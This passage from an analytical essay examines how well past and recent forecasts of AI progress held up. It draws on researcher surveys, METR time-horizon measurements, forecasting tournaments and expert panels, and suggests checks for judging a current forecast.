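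This is evidence that failures made some researchers too pessimistic, but it doesn't show that hands-on work did. The failures that misled them came from papers about older systems. Someone who had used the newest model would have been less likely to make the mistake than someone who had only read about its predecessors.

Bowman's main explanation is that researchers overcorrected after companies and newspapers exaggerated what AI could do. He also suggests that some may have stressed the limits of language systems to discourage harmful uses. Both explanations could apply to researchers with or without hands-on engineering experience.

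A 2022 survey of several hundred language researchers, which Julian Michael led and Bowman worked on, indirectly supports this. Respondents gave their own opinions and guessed everyone else's. One statement was that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important language problem, given the computing power and data that could exist this century. Only 17% agreed, but the respondents guessed that 47% would. Researchers who believe their field is full of enthusiasts may feel a duty to sound cautious. The survey didn't collect dated forecasts, though, so it can't show whether that feeling led anyone to forecast later dates.

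### Alex Irpan's revisions

Alex Irpan, who worked on robot learning at Google, is unusual in having published several forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Nobody can score them yet, but the way he revised his dates is informative.

| Date of forecast | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2045 | 2050 | 2070 |
| August 2020 | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 |
| January 2024 | 2028 | 2045 | 2070 |

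Irpan knew the frustrations of the work well. In February 2018 he published a widely read essay on how often deep reinforcement learning, the training of neural networks by trial and error, fails in practice. In 2020, when he moved his forecast dates earlier, one reason he gave was that he had not allowed for better tools, which is very close to the mistake Yudkowsky described.

Irpan made his 2015 forecast before he joined Google, and he moved the dates earlier after several years of professional engineering. But GPT-3 had also impressed him in the meantime, and it led many people with no engineering experience to move their forecasts earlier too. The revisions therefore show that a technically trained person can forget to allow for better tools, but not that building systems causes the omission.

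### How developers misjudged AI's effect on their own speed

All these explanations assume that people learn something, right or wrong, from working with a technology. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) tested how well people judge the effect of a tool they are using. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the experiment with 16 programmers, who supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. The tasks took two hours on average, and the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI tools on each one.

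Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

The finding of a slowdown is out of date. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took returning programmers 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more) and newly recruited ones 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more), so a small slowdown is still possible for both groups. METR thinks that AI probably sped programmers up by late 2025, and that the true gain could be much larger than its estimates. In a progress report, METR (2026) explained that programmers had held back work that they expected AI to accelerate. Many also ran several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long each task took.

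METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than the slowdown, which it suspected might not generalize. METR (2026), which surveyed people about their gains from AI, again warned that respondents struggle to answer complex questions about quantities accurately.

The experiment is a reason not to trust practical experience too much. These programmers used the tools directly and finished a task every few hours, but they never saw how long the same task would have taken without AI, so they had nothing to check their impressions against. They also erred in AI's favour, so daily contact with a tool's faults doesn't automatically make people underrate it.

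Outsiders were even less accurate, with economists predicting that AI would cut the time by 39% and machine learning experts predicting 38%. The programmers predicted 24%, and their smaller error slightly favours the view that practical knowledge helps. But this is limited evidence about AI researchers' forecasts, because the programmers were using AI rather than building it, and were estimating their own near-term speed rather than a field's progress over ten years.

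### What the evidence supports

The evidence doesn't show that hands-on experience led researchers to expect progress in language later than it came. The HellaSwag calculation and Irpan's account suggest that people underestimated progress when they reasoned from current methods, so the effort mechanism probably describes a real mistake. But people who had never trained a model made it too, and no source shows that model builders made it more often. The visible-failure mechanism has weaker support, because the best-documented cases involve failures that researchers had read about in old papers. The most common error among the named forecasters was a project team's optimism about its own program.

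A randomised experiment could settle the question. Researchers would recruit people with some training in machine learning and randomly assign them to three groups. For three months, one group would build language systems, another would test finished systems and record their mistakes, and the third would read published results. Before and after, everyone would estimate the probabilities of the same 40 events, with deadlines from six months to five years. Some events would concern the methods the builders had used.

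The main measure would be the average signed error,

(1/N) Σᵢ (fᵢ − oᵢ),

where fᵢ is the probability given to event i and oᵢ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A negative result means that the forecaster expected too little. Someone who gives a 30% chance to each of ten events, six of which happen, has an error of 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. Unlike the Brier score, this measure shows the direction of the mistake.

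If effort biases forecasts, the builders' errors should become more negative than the other groups', especially for long deadlines. If seeing failures biases forecasts, the testers' errors should become more negative too. Faith in their own method should make the builders' errors more positive on events that involve that method, and useful practical knowledge should improve their Brier scores.

The experiment would need a fairly large sample. If people's average probabilities have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, then an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five points between two groups requires

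2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15 / 5)² ≈ 141

people in each, or about 420 for all three. That is somewhat more than answered the whole 2016 survey. Three months is also much shorter than a career, so a null result would not rule out a bias that builds up over decades.

The next large survey of researchers could include a cheaper test. It would ask how many hours a week each person spends training or debugging models, because seniority and citations don't measure this. Before giving any dates, a random half of the respondents would describe something a student can now do in a week that nobody could do five years ago. If researchers fail to account for better tools, this reminder should make their forecast dates earlier. If hands-on work causes that failure, the reminder should have the largest effect on those who do the most hands-on work.

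The organisers could see whether experience had shifted the forecasts as soon as they collected them, because the outcome cancels out when one group's signed error is subtracted from another's for the same event: (f₁ − o) − (f₂ − o) = f₁ − f₂. They would have to wait for the deadlines to find out whether the shift was a mistake.

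## How to use this record when judging a current forecast

The record from 2014 to 2019 suggests six checks for deciding how far to trust a forecast before its deadline. Enough forecasts made since 2022 have reached their deadlines to show which of these checks would have helped.

### Six checks

1. Find the event and the deadline. Write down what would have to happen, by when, and who would rule on it. Only ten of the 24 entries on the two scorecards of named researchers were specific enough to score, and several of those ten got different marks on the lenient and strict readings.

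2. Look for an earlier answer from the same group. In both 2016 and 2022, researchers put answering questions without definite answers ten years away. A wait that never gets shorter may just be a habit.

3. Compare answers to different wordings. In 2023, researchers' dates for automating every task and every occupation were 69 years apart. If the organisers used only one wording, nobody knows how much of the date comes from the question.

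4. Look for a scored record on short-range questions of the same kind. Miles Brundage thought he did best in areas he knew well, such as Atari games.

5. Compare the forecast with measured trends and the latest results. In 2022, respondents gave future dates for three tasks that machines had already done. Trends can mislead too, as the Winograd scores did just before pretraining sped them up.

6. Widen the range. At least five of the 29 tasks still undone in 2022 arrived before the dates to which respondents had given a 10% chance, mostly because of ChatGPT. One advance can upset many forecasts at once. A rough rule is to read a stated 10% chance of early arrival as about 20%, and to leave similar room at the late end, because project teams missed all three of their own dated goals. The 20% is a judgement, as the data are too thin to estimate it.

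### How forecasts made since 2022 turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on short-range questions). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known answers. Both groups gave low probabilities to the progress AI later made.

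| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

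If we score these forecasts as four yes-or-no events, the Brier scores are 0.82 and 0.58, far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But all four events happened, so these scores can only show whether the forecasters were too cautious. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

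Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. That result supports checking a forecast against the trend, although many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which are easy for such rules to predict. People's short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so a good score on next year's questions is little help in deciding whose view of 2100 to believe.

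In a survey taken around the end of 2024, 421 people made better forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The last column divides the actual rise by the predicted one, so a figure above 1 means they predicted too small a rise.

| Quantity | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Ratio |
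|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench (security contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
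| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

The SWE-bench ratio depends on the starting point. OpenAI's o3 model soon raised the best score to 71.7%, and measured from that score the ratio is only 0.6. The survey's outdated starting figure does not explain the revenue miss as easily. Tripling the better figure of $6.4 billion, in line with the faster growth rates respondents mentioned, would still have missed, with a forecast of $19.2 billion.

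Respondents also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three, so the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as guessing 50% each time. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than other respondents did, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

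*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, has AI automating coding and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. The forecasters checked the first year in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They had expected SWE-bench scores to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best system reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the $18 billion they had forecast. Overall, they estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

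The 65% figure comes from averaging within categories first, which they did because seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power. A plain average of the 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. An important comparison, on coding ability, also has two results because the original graph contained an error. Progress ran at 66% of the pace shown on the faulty graph, but 104% of the pace the graph should have shown.

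Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, came third in the 2025 survey. In January 2026 she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts had been too high for most benchmark scores and far too low for revenue. She then made forecasts for the end of 2026, including one for METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The record was just under five hours, and she predicted 24 hours, with a 60% range of about 15 to 40.

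By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66, and Cotra (2026) thought her January forecast was much too low. She raised it to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new, harder set of tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace the figure at the end of December would be about 35 hours, inside her January range and far below her March guess. The comparison is loose because she wasn't forecasting results on these tasks, but for now her January forecast looks better than her March one.

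Her August review, also in Planned Obsolescence (2026), covers ten other tasks. She had put the chance that AI could do each task by the end of the year at 80% for five of them and 20% for the other five. By August 13, AI had beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and it could probably make a simple visual novel. It had also proved new theorems that were arguably enough for a paper in a leading journal, one of the tasks she had put at 20%. It was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

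The tally narrowly supports her view. Her probabilities add up to five tasks by the end of December, or about three by mid-August at a steady pace, and four had been achieved by then. Reversing one disputed ruling would remove the difference. If exactly one more of the likelier tasks is achieved before the year ends, four of her five 80% forecasts and one of her five 20% forecasts will have come true. She would then have a Brier score of 0.16 and perfect calibration, even though she was too cautious as of August.

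Forecasters err in both directions, and the direction depends partly on the subject. They predicted scores that were too high on SWE-bench and too low on Cybench. They underestimated revenue and breakthroughs in mathematics, and overestimated public concern about technology. Revisions also go in both directions. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the chance of AI research being fully automated before 2028, partly because progress that year had not been unusually fast. Redwood Research's later *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes several models in a row that exceeded expectations.

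### A live example from May 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks the same people for forecasts every month. It includes 339 experts, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), as well as superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives their answers from April 20 to May 11, 2026. One question was when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037.

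**The event and the deadline.** The question relies on METR's benchmark, so it has a measurable outcome, but two details could change the date. "Eight hours or more" could include tasks that take weeks, which is harder than an 80% time horizon of eight hours. The other detail is which tasks METR uses. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the set it was using that spring. METR fits a curve to each model's results, roughly

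p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β],

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In April the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, about an eighth of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 2/3. With that β, a model with an 80% horizon of eight hours would have a 50% horizon of 64, far beyond what the old tasks could measure.

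**Earlier answers.** The panel has no earlier date for this event, so nobody can calculate a slip. It has repeated one other question, about how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The same people answered both times about the same year, so the rise reflects a small but real change of mind.

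**Other wordings.** The institute also asked for the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026, and the answers conflict with the dates. If the horizon doubles every d months, the wait from a horizon of a hours to one of b hours is

d × log₂(b / a).

The experts expected growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, growth from 3.4 to 8 hours would take about nine more months.

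| Group | Expected 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Eight hours at that pace | Date the group gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | September 2027 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | September 2027 | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | December 2027 | 2037 |

The three groups nearly agree about 2026 but differ by up to nine years about what follows. Some respondents may expect a slowdown, or may have read "eight hours or more" strictly. But the public's answer looks much like the results of wording effects in the older surveys, because a jump from 2027 to 2037 would require progress to almost stop.

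In the 2022 tournament's short-range forecasts on AI, superforecasters were more cautious than experts and further from the truth. In this panel the superforecasters are the bolder group, so trusting the experts over them because of the 2022 result could be a mistake. The panel's forecasts for 2026 can already be partly checked. On May 8, METR reported an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the growth the experts expected by December came within three weeks of the survey's opening.

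Readers can also get another opinion on a forecast from an AI system. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions, but how far this extends to less conventional questions still needs testing.

Measured trends suggest that the 80% horizon will reach eight hours well before 2030. If it doubles every 3.6 months from the Mythos result, it reaches eight hours in October 2026, and if it doubles every seven months, it does so in February 2027. A third estimate starts from the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues report at 50% success. If the 80% horizon is still about an eighth of that, it was about 3.4 hours in November and should reach eight in April 2027.

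The trend seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that large would move the date by only four months at the faster pace and eight at the slower one.

Performance in ordinary work is a much bigger source of doubt. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with figures from OpenAI and Google about their own work. Naam estimated from benchmark scores that the best models had a horizon of 26.7 hours in September. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes. Getting from 12 minutes to eight hours requires 5.3 doublings. Even at METR's pace, that would take until spring 2028, and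 at one doubling every seven months it would take until autumn 2029. A forecast of 2030 therefore looks late for METR's tasks but reasonable for real work inside a company, which some experts may have had in mind.

A fair central range for the event, as METR would measure it, is late 2026 to 2028, with a tail into the 2030s in case progress slows or the longer tasks prove much harder. The superforecasters' forecast of 2028 is at the edge of the central range, and the experts' forecast of 2030 is outside it.

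The panel's best-known forecast, a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), needs more care because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gives that an 80% chance. Without the assumption, the median date is the year when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. The experts put that probability at 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, so a straight line between them gives about 2057. The forecast is also about the panel's own future opinion, because AGI counts as having arrived when more than half the panel agrees that it exists.

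### A vote share reported as a probability

An earlier question to the panel caused a public argument. The organisers described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would, at that time, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. The institute first reported this predicted share of the panel as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

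Critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one forecaster is certain that 2030 will be a borderline case in which 23% of the panel votes "rapid". Another sees a 23% chance of a change so dramatic that everyone votes "rapid", and otherwise expects no such votes. Both should answer 23%, even though the first sees no chance of dramatic change. The expected share of votes equals the probability of rapid change only if the whole panel will agree about what happened.

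The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the criticism and changed its report and launch post to say that experts expected 23% of the panel to choose that scenario. The right way to score this forecast in 2030 is to compare 23% with the actual vote share. A Brier score would treat the 23% as a probability, which the experts were never asked to give.

Critics also objected to the slow scenario, the least ambitious of the three. In it, AI completes about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots make coffee. A researcher at the institute replied that people were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covers anything slower. That answers the logical objection, but such an ambitious lowest option may still have led people to expect more progress.

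Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's summary of a February 2026 survey left out nuance from the full report. Good Judgment had an interest in the answer, because it sells superforecasters' work and the question was when AI would outperform them. But its advice to read the full report is still sound.

### Whether lessons from language carry over

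The lessons of this record may apply to current forecasts because most of the mistakes had little to do with language. People who give different dates for tasks and occupations will do so whatever the technology, and respondents who haven't seen the latest results can misdate progress in any field. There is also still a gap between passing a test and doing the job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index of benchmark results.

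One argument against relying on this record is that forecasters now have better data. In 2016 nobody had a single measure of AI ability that covered several years and many kinds of task, so a researcher asked about history essays had little to extrapolate. METR now has a series going back to models from 2019, which measures AI ability by how long the tasks it can complete take people. But extending that trend assumes that each doubling of task length is about equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes METR's assumption is close to correct, so the problem affects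 the early part of the trend more than the recent part.

The stronger counterargument is that AI has started to speed up AI research, which hardly happened between 2014 and 2019. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as it had been historically. The evaluators would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If each improvement in AI keeps speeding up the next, extrapolating a trend measured before this began will give dates that are too late.

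A small experiment also suggests this. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. But this was a pilot on one task with an easily measured result.

Research also includes work that is much harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI ability sped up around 2024, but cautions that it may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Anthropic redacted most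 of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate of doubled progress.

On balance, this record is useful for interpreting a current forecast but not for estimating how fast progress will be. The wording of a question still changes the answers, and benchmark scores still differ from useful work. But we can't estimate how long it will take to automate research from the seven years that researchers expected to wait for a machine-written history essay.

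### Why there is no correction factor

The old record yields no correction factor for current forecasts. That researchers were too cautious about question answering does not justify moving a forecast of 2035 five years earlier. Project teams in the same period were too optimistic, and making every date in the 2016 survey either 1.5 times closer or 1.5 times further away worsened its score.

The AI Futures Project's revisions show how unreliable a factor can become over time. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) moved the group's median date for fully automated coding later by three to five years, mainly because of changes to the model and less because of new evidence. Early in 2026 the group calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower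 growth in computing power and staff, it expected the move between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The group changed its mind in November because of METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027. They estimate that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Anyone who had used the 65% figure to push the scenario's dates back would have done so less than a year before its authors brought their own dates forward. Their new forecast may be wrong too, but part of it can be checked soon, because they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.
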